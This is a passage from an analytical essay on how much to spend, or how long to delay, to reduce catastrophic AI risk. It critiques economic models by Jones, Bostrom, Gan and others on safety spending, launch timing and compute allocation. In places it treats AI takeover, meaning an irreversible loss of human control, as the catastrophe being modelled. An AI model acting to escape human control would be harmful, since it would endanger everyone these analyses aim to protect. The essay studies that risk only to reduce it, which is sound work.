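The assumptions exclude some important cases, such as a project that removes no risk until it is finished and then removes all of it. Such a project can be worth almost the whole expected loss. Gordon and Loeb also assumed a firm that cares only about expected money and faces a fixed loss, and they set catastrophic losses aside. A society that dreads catastrophe more than its dollar value suggests could rationally spend more, though raising L can account for that. L must also include the harm to everyone affected, which is much larger than a company's own loss.

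### Jones's model

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) is the best-known attempt to estimate the right amount of spending. Jones starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts put the risk from AI at least that high, so a comparable sacrifice might be worthwhile.

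His model has one representative person, who divides income y between consumption c and safety spending x. AI arrives regardless and carries a single risk of killing everyone at the end of a period of T years. The person maximizes

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) βV,

where u(c) is well-being from consumption now, V is the value of the life that follows if all goes well, and β discounts the future. The best choice satisfies the first-order condition

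u′(c) = −δ′(x) βV.

This is the stopping rule again, with the cost measured in lost well-being. Each further sacrifice hurts more than the last, because the person has less left to consume. Risk falls toward a floor:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ e^(−αNx).

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the fraction of it that spending could ever remove, N is the number of people, and α measures how well spending works. The baseline has a 1% risk over ten years, half of which is removable. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%, as Jones states in slides from August 2025.

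In Jones's baseline, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the risk to 0.67%. Optimal spending falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is removable. It rises to 29.5% if a future generation the size of today's population also counts. To allow for uncertainty, Jones ran the model 10 million times, drawing the initial risk evenly from 0% to 2%, the removable fraction from 0 to 1, and the share removed by a year's GDP from 0 to 0.99. He also varied the value of life and the length of the period. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across the runs. It was at least 1% in about 65% of them and zero in 33%. The runs with zero spending combined a low risk with spending that did little to reduce it.

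For the last part of the risk, the runs with no spending are the interesting ones. Jones gives an approximation for the best share of GDP, s:

s ≈ φδ₀ × (value of life) − 1/(ξT),

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates. After discounting, and allowing for the ten years that have passed, life is worth about 120 years of consumption. With the other baseline values this gives s ≈ 60δ₀ − 0.2, which is 40% of GDP at a 1% risk and reaches zero at a risk of a third of a percent. Below that, the baseline society spends nothing.

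The exact equation gives a somewhat lower limit, about 0.24%. At a risk of a third of a percent, the optimal spending is still 3.8% of GDP. The approximation sets the limit too high because it assumes that risk falls in a straight line over the first year's worth of GDP, while in the model it falls fastest at the start. Under either version, a society facing the developer's 0.1% risk should spend nothing.

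This conclusion comes almost entirely from ξ. At a starting risk of 0.1%, spending a year's GDP, about $29 trillion, would remove 0.025 percentage points of risk, a reduction worth less than $1 trillion. In the two-curve example, the first $1 billion removes half a percentage point, which is more than 50,000 times as much per dollar as Jones's first year of GDP removes.

By the same check, even the baseline spending costs more than it is worth. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs about $134,000 per person at US income of $85,000. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. Even the first dollar returns only about 40 cents. The spending also exceeds the Gordon-Loeb ceiling, although the model's curve meets the condition for that ceiling to apply. The removable risk is an expected loss of 0.6 years of GDP, so the ceiling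 is about 0.22 years of GDP in total, or 2.2% of GDP a year for ten years.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. Jones uses one unit of income to represent the full ten years when he calculates how much spending reduces risk, but he values life in single years of consumption. This makes life ten times too valuable relative to the cost. With consistent units, optimal spending under the exact equation is zero when the risk is below about 2.4%, so the baseline optimum is zero. Spending at a 1% risk would be worthwhile only if a year's GDP removed more than about 80% of the removable risk. The simulations use the same mismatched units, so their 8.1% average is also too high.

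These points don't undermine Jones's simpler argument, which does spread the cost over the years. In that argument, eliminating a 1% risk is worth $100,000 per person, or 5% to 10% of income a year for one or two decades. These points also don't refute the claim in his slides that $100 billion is easy to justify. At $10 million per life, $100 billion pays for itself if it lowers the risk to Americans by 0.003 percentage points. Few people who take a 1% risk seriously would doubt that this much money could remove a three-hundredth of it. Someone who thinks the risk is already down to 0.01% would have to believe the same money could remove nearly a third of it.

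How much to spend depends mainly on how much risk the next dollar removes, and nobody has measured that for catastrophes. Lashkari suggests that people averse to ambiguity might plan for the worst plausible case. Applying this only to the size of the risk favors more spending. But the worst case for effectiveness is that spending achieves nothing, and people who planned for that would not spend the money.

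### How large the loss is

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts Jones's conclusion that society should invest much more, but doubts that his benchmarks show what people will pay to prevent extinction. She compares AI with asteroids, another threat to the whole planet. She puts US spending on asteroid defense at a generous $3 billion and estimates that it has halved a yearly risk of about 2.4 in a million. Over ten years, that saves around 4,000 American lives on average, or one for every $0.75 million spent. Jones's comparable figure is $7.5 million.

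Chevalier acknowledges that the estimate is rough. It also treats an asteroid big enough to destroy a city as if it would kill every American. Counting only asteroids that might end civilization raises the figure to about $1.2 million, still far too low to close the gap.

Low spending has several possible explanations. Chevalier suggests that people may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or may find small probabilities hard to grasp. She also points out that a country that pays for asteroid defense protects everyone else for free. Only the first explanation is a reason to use a smaller L. A 2023 survey she cites found that only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not defend against asteroids, so indifference to extinction is an unlikely explanation.

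In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) estimate the largest one-time risk of extinction that people should accept in return for AI that raises economic growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. Their preferred estimate is 0.28%.

How much risk is acceptable depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption stops improving life. The model represents this with a parameter θ and uses a value of 1.5. The acceptable risk is 45% if θ is 1 and about 0.001% if θ is 2. Most of the cited estimates of θ are above 1, which is some reason to prefer the cautious end of that range.

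A less visible assumption, how far people today live above subsistence, matters about as much. The model measures consumption in multiples of subsistence, the level below which people die, and gives death a well-being of zero. The results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times subsistence. At θ = 1.5, they already have 99.5% of the greatest well-being that any amount of wealth could bring, so growth can add almost nothing. If they consumed 100 times subsistence instead, the same formula would put the acceptable risk at about 6%. The 0.28% figure therefore gives little guidance on where a developer should stop.

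Growiec and Prettner calculate that in a world with 30% growth, people would permanently give up 87.5% of their consumption to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction, even with θ = 1. They conclude that there is a colossal underinvestment in safety. This willingness to pay supports their conclusion only if more spending would remove a good deal of risk, and their model does not specify how much it would remove.

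### The cost of saving a life

A philanthropist or a health minister might instead ask how many lives the same money would save elsewhere. This was Breyer's complaint about the waste site.

Suppose that $1 billion halves a worldwide risk r of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people alive. On average this saves 4 billion × r lives, at a cost of $0.25/r per life. That is $25 per life if the risk is 1%, and $250 if it is 0.1%. The cost exceeds $5,000, a common figure for the best health charities, once the risk is below 0.005%. It exceeds $10 million only when the risk is below one in 40 million.

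Between those two levels, spending another $1 billion passes the test that US agencies apply, but the money would save more people if it went to health charities. If the risk starts at 1% and follows the halving curve, a philanthropist would pay for eight halvings and stop at about 0.004%. On the slower curve, where the cost rises sooner, the philanthropist would stop after spending $19 billion, at a risk of 0.05%. The comparison with charities matters only if the money could go to them, and a developer deciding whether to delay a release does not usually have that choice.

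Shulman and Thornley propose a decade of US measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, costing less than $400 billion. They expect these measures to lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. A 0.1-point reduction would save 181,500 American lives on average. Valuing each life at $7 million and discounting the benefit at 7% a year for ten years, they estimate that the reduction is worth at least $646 billion, more than the measures would cost. Their best guess is that the measures would lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points.

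Worldwide, a cut of 0.1 points saves 5 million lives at $80,000 each. This is excellent value for a government but much worse than the best charities offer.

The estimated risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points is the weak part of the argument. Shulman and Thornley support it by imagining a thousand versions of our world and judging it plausible that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. That is a modest claim, but it isn't a measurement. They also assess the measures as a package, which could be worth funding even if some of its parts cost more than they are worth. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost, and we can't tell much from the total about whether an eleventh billion would be well spent.

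### Whether the last bit deserves extra weight

So far, we have valued a cut of 0.05 percentage points the same whatever the starting risk. Many people feel that a cut is worth more if it brings the risk to zero, and a puzzle from the economist Richard Zeckhauser brings out this feeling.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported in 1979 that most people, if forced to play Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver, would pay more to remove the only bullet than to remove one of four. Either way, their chance of dying falls by one in six.

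Standard theory gives the opposite answer for someone who has no use for money after death. Let the value of being alive with wealth w be u(w). Removing one of four bullets raises the chance of survival from two in six to three in six, so it is worth any payment m for which

(3/6) u(w − m) ≥ (2/6) u(w).

If u(w) is proportional to wealth, the most you should pay to remove one of four bullets is a third of everything you own. The most you should pay to remove the only bullet, which raises your chance of survival from five in six to certainty, is a sixth. The first amount is larger because with four bullets you will probably die and lose the use of your money anyway, so you give up less by spending it. John Pratt and Zeckhauser named this the dead-anyway effect in 1996.

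The dead-anyway effect is more relevant to extinction than to most causes of death, because extinction leaves nobody to inherit the money. But the effect is tiny at the levels of risk that a developer might call the last part. The value of a small cut is proportional to 1/(1 − p), where p is the total risk, so a cut made at 1% is worth only about 0.9% more than the same cut made at 0.1%. The effect therefore gives no reason to put extra weight on the last part of the risk, and almost no reason to put less weight on it.

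Experiments suggest that the preference for reducing a risk to zero is often a bias. In 1993 Jonathan Baron, Rajeev Gowda and Howard Kunreuther asked people to rank plans for cleaning up two hazardous sites, one causing eight cancer cases a year and the other four. Two of the plans prevented six cases. The third prevented five, including every case at the smaller site, and 42% of respondents ranked it above at least one of the other plans even though it left one more case of cancer.

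Reaching zero can still have extra value, because people may stop worrying and no longer need to pay for fences or inspections. The calculation should include these as savings. They would be hard to obtain for a frontier model, since nobody could confirm that the risk had reached zero, and the next model would bring a new risk. Safety may also become more valuable as the risk falls, because a safer world has a longer future to protect, but that is a separate argument about the size of the loss, not the value of reaching zero.

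### Future generations and tiny probabilities

The calculations above mostly count people alive today. Longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, object that extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have come later. If those lives count fully, L could be thousands or millions of times larger.

Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism but think it should play a limited part in government policy. They argue that basing policy on it would go too far, requiring extreme sacrifices from people today for minuscule reductions in risk, and that no democratic government could sustain such a policy. They also argue that it would add little, since the best measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. Further measures would reduce risk much less, partly because the earlier ones would have made them less useful.

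The two-curve example supports them on the amount of risk. The spending justified by present American lives alone removes over 99% of the initial 1% risk on either curve. Multiplying the loss by a thousand justifies another $10 billion on the halving curve, which removes less than one further chance in a million, and another $5.6 trillion on the slower curve, which removes about 53 chances in a million.

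A longtermist could fairly reply that 53 in a million is not small when the loss is $3,300 quadrillion, because removing that much risk would be worth about $175 trillion. And if safety were as expensive as Jones assumes, an ordinary cost-benefit test would leave most of the risk in place, so a larger L would make a great difference. Shulman and Thornley's claim that the two policies nearly agree depends on the first reductions in risk being cheap and the returns then diminishing steeply. They do give the future some weight in another way, by counting what people would pay to protect it. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors could rebuild.

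The more general objection is that tiny probabilities of vast losses should not decide everything. If the future could hold 10 quadrillion people, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion saves 10 million lives on average. Anyone who claimed even that small a reduction for a project could rank it above every hospital in the world, and such a claim is almost impossible to check.

This is a serious problem for arguments that rely on an enormous L, but a much smaller one for the opening example. The developer's month removes one chance in 2,000, which is larger than the risks economists use to measure the value of a statistical life. The slower curve stops at 55 in a million, still within the range regulators handle. At the waste site, the EPA's stricter limit aimed at a lifetime cancer risk of about one in a million. Only the halving curve stops below that, at risks smaller than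 regulators usually handle, and by then each further step costs $1 billion rather than trillions.

One response is to ignore any probability below some threshold, but the threshold is arbitrary and the result depends on how one divides up the risk. If the threshold were just above one in a million, a thousand releases could each pass with a risk of one in a million, although together they would carry a risk of 0.1%.

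## Paying for lower risk with delay and compute

The stopping rule measures safety effort in dollars, but the last reductions in risk often take time, which more money can shorten only partly. A developer can make many of the early fixes while it is still building a model. Later fixes tend to depend on testing the finished model, and the steps have to happen in order. Someone must find a flaw that appears once in 1,000 tests, repair it, then test again in case the repair caused another. A bigger team can run more tests at once, but it still has to find each flaw before repairing it.

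Delay also holds up everything the model would have done, so the loss depends on the value of the model and not on the size of the safety team. If ten researchers postpone a release by a month, their employer pays little in extra salaries but may lose a great deal in sales, and everyone else goes a month without the model's benefits. That loss is greatest for a system like the superintelligence in Bostrom's 2026 paper.

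### When waiting stops paying

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without a launch, people would live another 40 years on average. After a successful launch they would live about 1,400, because he assumes medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. A failed launch kills everyone at once. If r is the risk of failure, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − r) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any r below 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years, r would have to be below 33%.

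Most people would reject a 97% risk if they could wait for a lower one. In the next version of the model they can. The yearly hazard of death is m₀ = 1/40, or 2.5%, before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400, or about 0.07%, after a successful one. Safety work reduces the launch risk from its initial value r₀ at a rate s, so that r(t) = r₀ exp(−st). Someone who waits until time t can expect to live for

E(t) = (1 − exp(−m₀t))/m₀ + exp(−m₀t) (1 − r(t))/m₁

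more years. The first term is the years before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow.

Now compare launching at once with launching a short time dt later. Waiting gives a person dt more years of ordinary life. It also lowers the launch risk by s·r·dt, which is worth s·r·dt/m₁ years. Against this, the person has a chance m₀dt of dying before the launch and losing the (1 − r)/m₁ years it offered. Multiplying everything by m₁, the gains and the loss balance when m₁ + s·r = m₀(1 − r), which gives

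r* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s).

Waiting is worthwhile only while the launch risk is above r*, so the best wait is the time the risk takes to fall to r*, which is t* = (1/s) ln(r₀/r*). Bostrom reaches the same result in his Appendix A by setting the derivative of E(t) to zero. Repeating the calculation each year gives a shorter wait each time, because r* stays the same while the risk falls. Some online readers suspected that repeating it would postpone the launch forever, but the shrinking wait prevents this.

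When Bostrom writes 50% a year, he means that the risk halves every year, which makes s about 0.69 and r* about 3.4%. Starting from 5%, the risk takes 6.8 months to fall to 3.4%, which is the wait in his table. Setting s = 0.5 would give an r* of about 4.6%, but a continuous rate of 50% a year lowers the risk by only 39% over a year, because each day's cut applies to a smaller remainder.

The table below sets r*, calculated from the formula, beside the waits that Bostrom reports for five initial risks.

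| Yearly fall in risk | r* | From 1% | From 5% | From 20% | From 50% | From 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | none | none | none | none | none |
| 0.1% | 93% | none | none | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | none | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
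| 90% | 1.0% | none | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 1.7 months | 5.9 months | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

His full table also covers risks of 95% and 99%, and it matches the formula in every cell but one. For a starting risk of 95%, falling 1% a year, the wait should be 31.4 years. The table has 14.3, the same as the cell beside it, so this is probably a copying error.

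Very slow and very fast safety progress both favor an early launch. If progress is very slow, many people will die of other causes before the launch becomes much safer. If it is very fast, people should wait for a much lower risk, but the wait will be short. Starting from a 50% risk, the longest wait the formula gives is about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by roughly 8% a year.

In the first column, which matters most for the last part of the risk, only the fastest progress justifies a wait. The developer in the opening example expects even faster progress, halving its risk in a month. That makes r* about 0.3%, but the developer's risk is already lower, at 0.1%.

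### Which assumptions matter

The 1,400-year figure, which several readers called arbitrary, has a limited effect on r*, at least when safety improves quickly. With the risk halving yearly, r* would rise only from 3.4% to 3.5% if people could live for a million years after the launch. Even a gain of 20 years would put r* at 1.2%. A longer life after the launch makes dying before it worse, but it makes a failed launch worse by the same proportion.

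The hazard before the launch matters much more, and Bostrom's constant 2.5% a year is too high for short delays. At that rate, 200 million of 8 billion people would die each year. He writes that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8%. Both rates are compatible with an average of 40 years of life left, because most people die late in life. But the harm from a short delay depends on how many people die during it. With the actual death rate, r* falls from 3.4% to about 1%, and the best wait starting from a 5% risk grows from about seven months to a little over two years. Over several decades, the gap between the two rates would close as the people now alive grew old.

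This also changes the opening example, where the four-to-one ratio against waiting came from Bostrom's hazard. At the actual death rate, about 5.2 million people die in a month, while cutting the risk by 0.05 percentage points saves 4 million on average. Waiting is still worse, but small changes in the assumptions could reverse that.

For an ordinary new model, a month's delay would save far more lives on average than it would lose. Suppose the model would lower death rates worldwide by 1% as soon as it came out, which would be a remarkable achievement. Delaying it by a month would then lead to about 52,000 more deaths, and the 4 million lives saved on average would be nearly 80 times as many.

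Bostrom also considers people who discount the future at 3% a year. The denominator then includes the discount rate as well as s, so r* falls. The wait from a starting risk of 5% grows only from 6.8 months to 7.5 if the risk halves every year. But if the risk falls by 1% a year, people facing a 50% risk should wait 29 years instead of launching at once.

If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, a starting risk of 5% no longer justifies any wait. Further improvements in quality have a limited effect, for the same reason that further increases in length do, and r* can never rise above 7.4%. Finally, people may value each extra year of life less than the one before. With a moderate version of this preference, taken from studies of health choices, a starting risk of 5% again justifies a wait, this time of 4.4 months. So as long as safety improves quickly, these disagreements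 about what to value shift the launch by a few months.

Safety work may not progress at a steady rate either. In a later version of the model, progress is moderate until the system exists, very fast for weeks or months once researchers can study it, and fast for about another year. It then slows, and after several years almost stops. The best plan is often to pause for months or a few years after the system exists, and it can even help to hurry beforehand to reach the period of fast progress sooner (Bostrom's "swift to harbor, slow to berth").

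Researchers plausibly learn most once they can test the real system, but the rates of progress are assumed, not measured. If a developer hurried toward a period of rapid progress that didn't come, it would have given up safety work for nothing.

The model also assumes that developers can learn during the pause and act on what they learn. In one version, researchers test the system each time its risk has fallen by another fifth, and it fails a test with a probability equal to its risk. A system with an 80% risk soon fails a test. One with a 5% risk passes 95% of the time and one with a 1% risk passes 99% of the time, so a pass barely helps researchers tell them apart. Good results on these tests can justify an early launch, but the tests help little with the last part of the risk.

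Other ways of prolonging life would make waiting safer. If ordinary medicine doubled the remaining life expectancy to 80 years, r* would halve to about 1.7%. Bostrom tests a much larger fall in mortality and finds that it favors longer pauses, though seldom dramatically longer, because he discounts the future and assumes that safety progress slows over time. Some readers objected that he never estimates how likely such medical progress is. He has agreed that such progress would justify a later launch, but notes that technical progress has been slow so far.

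### Counting only humanity's survival

Ordinary deaths drop out of the calculation for someone who cares only whether humanity survives. The background hazard is then the yearly probability δ that something other than the launch causes extinction. If a successful launch would end that danger, the probability that humanity survives is

S(t) = exp(−δt) (1 − r(t)).

Waiting a short time lowers the launch risk by s·r·dt and adds a chance δdt of losing everything first. The two balance at

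r* = δ/(δ + s).

With a hazard of 0.1% a year and s = 0.5, r* is about 0.2%. If the risk halves every year, it is about 0.14%. Both are less than a twentieth of the corresponding figures for people now alive. If the launch risk starts at 5%, someone who wants humanity to survive should wait about five years, compared with the 6.8 months in Bostrom's table.

The opening example now has the opposite answer. A month of waiting adds about 0.008 percentage points of extinction risk but removes 0.05, about six times as much. If each further month also halved the risk, the developer should wait about three months in total and launch with a risk of about 0.012%.

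Binder published a version of this model in 2021. As Bostrom describes it, the best moment to launch comes when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. In the notation above, the condition is s·r/(1 − r) = δ, where the left side is the proportional growth rate of the chance of a successful launch. Binder was surprised that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble, which makes sense if safety improves slowly. With s = 0.1 and the same hazard, r* is 1%. A government that cared only about its own survival and put its chance of destruction at 1% a year would accept a launch risk of 9%.

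All of this depends on the hazard δ, which nobody knows. When safety improves quickly, r* is almost proportional to δ, so a hazard of 0.01% a year would lower r* from 0.14% to 0.014%. The hazard may also change during the wait. Bostrom suggests that systems just short of superintelligence could make the world more dangerous by spreading bioweapons or provoking a war, which would favor shorter pauses.

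Nick Bostrom's earlier paper "Astronomical Waste" (2003) allowed for very long delays. Suppose civilization could last a billion years. A year's delay would forfeit a billionth of that future, so lowering the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of up to 10 million years. But the background hazard accumulates during the wait, so for someone who values the distant future, the main drawback of delay is the chance that civilization never reaches it.

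Few people hold either view in its pure form. Suppose the risk halves every year. If a good future for later generations counts for as much, in total, as the long lives that a successful launch would give everyone now alive, r* is about 1.8%. If it counts for ten times as much, r* is about 0.45%. So even someone who is only partly longtermist can want a much lower launch risk than Bostrom's main tables imply.

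### Consent and distribution

Häggström objects that Bostrom's analysis leaves out most of what people care about. Many want humanity to continue after their own deaths. Bostrom considers people's concern for others but argues that it roughly cancels out, since the old care about their grandchildren and the young about their grandparents. That argument covers only people now alive. Häggström expects that the average person would not accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000.

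He also thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Requiring everyone to consent would amount to a ban, which he considers excessive. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent.

Consent matters because people's interests differ. With the risk halving yearly, the formula gives an r* of about 12.5% for someone with ten years left to live and 2.2% for someone with 60. Bostrom acknowledges that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch, and he argues that giving extra weight to those who are worse off would bring the best date forward. Any launch date would expose some people to a risk that is against their interests, and an average over the population does not show that they have agreed to it.

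Another objection is that the formula ignores how the deaths are distributed. If the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, then under the formula the best time to launch is after almost nine years, when the risk is 32%. The calculation would be the same if the launch were certain to kill 32% of humanity and give the rest very long lives. Bostrom himself notes that the risk can be read as the expected share of people who die. Almost everyone would call a plan to kill 32% of humanity monstrous, yet it would leave survivors who could have children and rebuild, whereas a launch with a 32% risk of killing everyone might leave nobody.

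A defender of the first plan can reply that a gamble gives everyone the same chance, while the second plan sacrifices some people for others. Bostrom has made the related point that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. This explains part of the horror at the second plan, but it doesn't make the first acceptable to someone who thinks the end of humanity is worse than the deaths of everyone alive.

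Critics also doubt that the benefits would reach everyone. In the formulas, a successful launch lengthens every life. If only half of humanity got the treatment, the average gain would be smaller, and everyone else would have faced the risk without benefiting. Some readers also feared that after a failed launch, whoever controlled a superintelligence could keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which they considered worse than a quick death.

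Bostrom mainly answers that he never claimed to cover everything. He warns at the top of the online version that other important factors would also affect the best date. He has told critics that he would not endorse the perspective of existing people as the whole truth, and compared it to one caucus in a moral parliament. He added that governments already give far more weight to citizens alive today than to people who might live in the distant future.

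Häggström anticipates this defense and calls it deniability, because Bostrom chose to publish this half of the analysis first. Bostrom says the companion analysis, which would count future generations, may never appear. The criticism does not affect the derivation, which is sound, but it is a fair warning about how others may use the paper. Changing whose interests count can change the acceptable risk more than twentyfold, so anyone who cites Bostrom's waiting times as advice has already largely determined the answer by leaving out future generations.

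### Paying with compute

A developer can also lower risk by moving computing power from other uses into safety research, without delaying its release. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a developer that divides its compute among three uses. At full speed, 50% goes to research on stronger models, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers.

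The scenario covers the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects this to take 18 months at full speed. In its worked example, the probability of catastrophe over those months is 75%, where catastrophe means an irreversible loss of human control.

Extra safety compute can come from the compute used to serve customers, which leaves the dates of new models unchanged, or from research on stronger models, which slows development. Slower development gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate before each new level of capability, but it also exposes the world to each dangerous model for longer and delays better models for customers.

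Suppose customers give up 11.5% of the value they would have received during the period, or about two months' worth. If the developer does most of the extra safety work early, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% at full speed to 51%. If the probability at full speed is 25%, the same policy lowers it to 14%. Early work is more valuable because what researchers learn protects every later model.

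In both cases the policy roughly halves the total hazard over the whole period. If the same pattern held for a developer starting at 0.1%, giving up two months' worth of services would lower the risk by only about 0.05 percentage points. That is the same reduction as in the opening example, but it would come from providing less service to customers instead of from a later release.

Taking compute from customers can hurt them more than slowing development does. When development ends, the compute used to build stronger models becomes available for other uses. If customers can use it at once, they lose a lot when development slows. If they can't, they lose much less. In the baseline scenario, slowing development hurts customers less than taking their compute unless they receive at least 63.5% of all compute after development ends.

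The better choice also depends on how much of a developer's compute goes to research. If that share is above 64%, slowing research is the better way to get extra safety, even if customers can use all the compute it frees. Gan reports that, according to one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If all of that was research on stronger models, this developer should get extra safety by slowing research. But some of it presumably went to safety research and internal use, so the true share may be below 64%.

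*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a second working paper by Gan (2026), starts from two promises that a regulator might make. The first is that the monthly hazard will stay under a ceiling, set close to a proposed limit of 1% a month for each company. The second is that no new level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late. Without protection, the hazard from the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times. With all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the full reduction takes at least 17.2 months. Development may last at most 30 months, which is the 18 it would take at full speed plus the 12 of permitted delay.

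This looks feasible, but spending 17.2 months only on safety research leaves less than 13 months for an 18-month development program. Growth in compute makes up part of the difference. The developer's total compute doubles every six months, so if it starts building a year late, it can follow the full-speed schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half and use the rest to continue safety research. Under this learn-first policy, the developer works only on safety at first, then follows the original development schedule with a later start.

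The policy meets both promises if safety research is productive enough. At the lowest productivity that is enough, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services, including everything they would have received in the first two years.

Averaging over five years understates the loss. A company that served no customers for two years would lose the revenue that pays for new chips, yet in the model its compute still grows on schedule. If safety research were as productive as in the baseline, the version with the smallest loss would spend 7.5 months learning first, and customers would lose only 4.1% of the five-year value.

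Even 8% is eighty times the risk in the opening example. Bostrom's formula, applied to safety progress this fast, gives an r* of around 1%. The comparison is rough, because he treats the danger as coming from a single launch, while Gan spreads it over the whole period. Waiting also has a larger downside in Gan's model, because the latest system stays in the world during a pause and continues to add risk. Still, neither model supports stopping at 8% if more safety work would keep halving the hazard at the same rate.

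Both working papers are weakest on whether it would. They are scenarios by a single author, who used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the text. He reports checking the output himself. The main risk figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, not from data. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much an extra month of safety research lowers the hazard. If the research were half as productive as he assumes, the 5.8 halvings would take more than 34 months even with all compute devoted to safety, and no policy could keep both promises.

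The shape of the curve matters as much. Gan assumes an exponential curve, on which each unit of safety knowledge removes the same fraction of the hazard. This is the most favorable of the three curves discussed earlier. On the power-law curve, if the first halving took the same 2.9 months, cutting the hazard by a factor of 57 would take more than 13 years.

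## When returns stop diminishing or turn negative

If each halving of the hazard takes twice as long as the last, few developers would keep working for 13 years. But returns on safety effort do not always diminish. Sometimes the next unit of effort removes more risk than the one before, or removes risk that is more valuable to remove, and sometimes it makes a catastrophe more likely.

### Systems that run billions of times

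Suppose customers give an AI system a billion tasks a year, and a failure on any one of them would cause a catastrophe. If each task fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in N tasks is very nearly

P = 1 − exp(−Np).

| Failure rate per task | Expected failures a year | Chance of catastrophe that year | Removed by the last tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
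| 1 in 100 million | 10 | 99.995% | |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 | 63% | 37 points |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.1 | 9.5% | 54 points |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.01 | 1.0% | 8.5 points |

The first tenfold cut reduces the expected failures from ten to one, but at least one failure is still likely. The second prevents less than one expected failure, yet it lowers the risk by more. A given relative cut lowers the risk most when the system would fail about once a year. While the system fails more often than that, each further cut of the same proportion lowers the risk by more than the one before. A developer that judged its work by the first year's results could easily stop just before further cuts began to lower the risk substantially.

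This depends on a single failure being catastrophic. If the failures were leaked passwords, the harm would depend on how many there were, and the expected number falls from 10 to 1 to 0.1, with the usual diminishing returns. The failures also have to be independent. If a hidden flaw would either disrupt thousands of tasks on the same day or never appear, the number of tasks hardly matters, because the risk is the chance that the flaw exists.

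The developer in the opening example, with a risk of 0.1%, is already past the bottom of the table, where returns diminish again. Repeated exposure matters more at the 20% yearly risk that the Redwood Research author considers possible. At that rate, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is 89%. Halving the yearly risk lowers that chance to 65%, a second halving lowers it to 40%, and a third to 22%. The second halving reduces the ten-year risk slightly more than the first, although it reduces the yearly risk by only half as much.

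### A longer future to protect

The same thing can happen over centuries. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, extends a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which every century that humanity survives has the same value v, and every century carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v(1 − r)/r.

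At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose someone lowers the risk in this century only, by an amount Δ. This adds a chance Δ of getting this century and the future that follows it, together worth v + V, or v/r, so the gain is Δv/r. At a risk of 20%, removing one percentage point is worth a twentieth of a century. At 0.1%, removing a point would be worth ten centuries, 200 times as much, but only a tenth of a point is left to remove. Removing all of this century's risk is worth exactly one century in both cases.

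In the table, all values are in centuries of human life at today's level.

| Risk per century | Value of the future | Removing 0.1 points this century | Halving this century's risk | Halving the risk in every century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 2% | 49 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 0.2% | 499 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 500 |

Thorstad uses the model against people who believe that the risk of extinction is very high and that reducing it is overwhelmingly important. If humanity faces a 20% risk in every century, it will probably not last long even if it survives this one. *High risk, low reward*, the later version of his paper, adds that the conflict between these beliefs gets worse if life improves over time. If the value of a century grows with the square of its number, a 10% relative cut in this century's risk is worth 4.5 centuries when the risk is 20% per century and nearly 50,000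 when it is 0.2%.

For the last part of the risk, the most important result is the one for lasting cuts. Removing a fraction f of the risk in every century is worth

f/(1 − f) × v/r.

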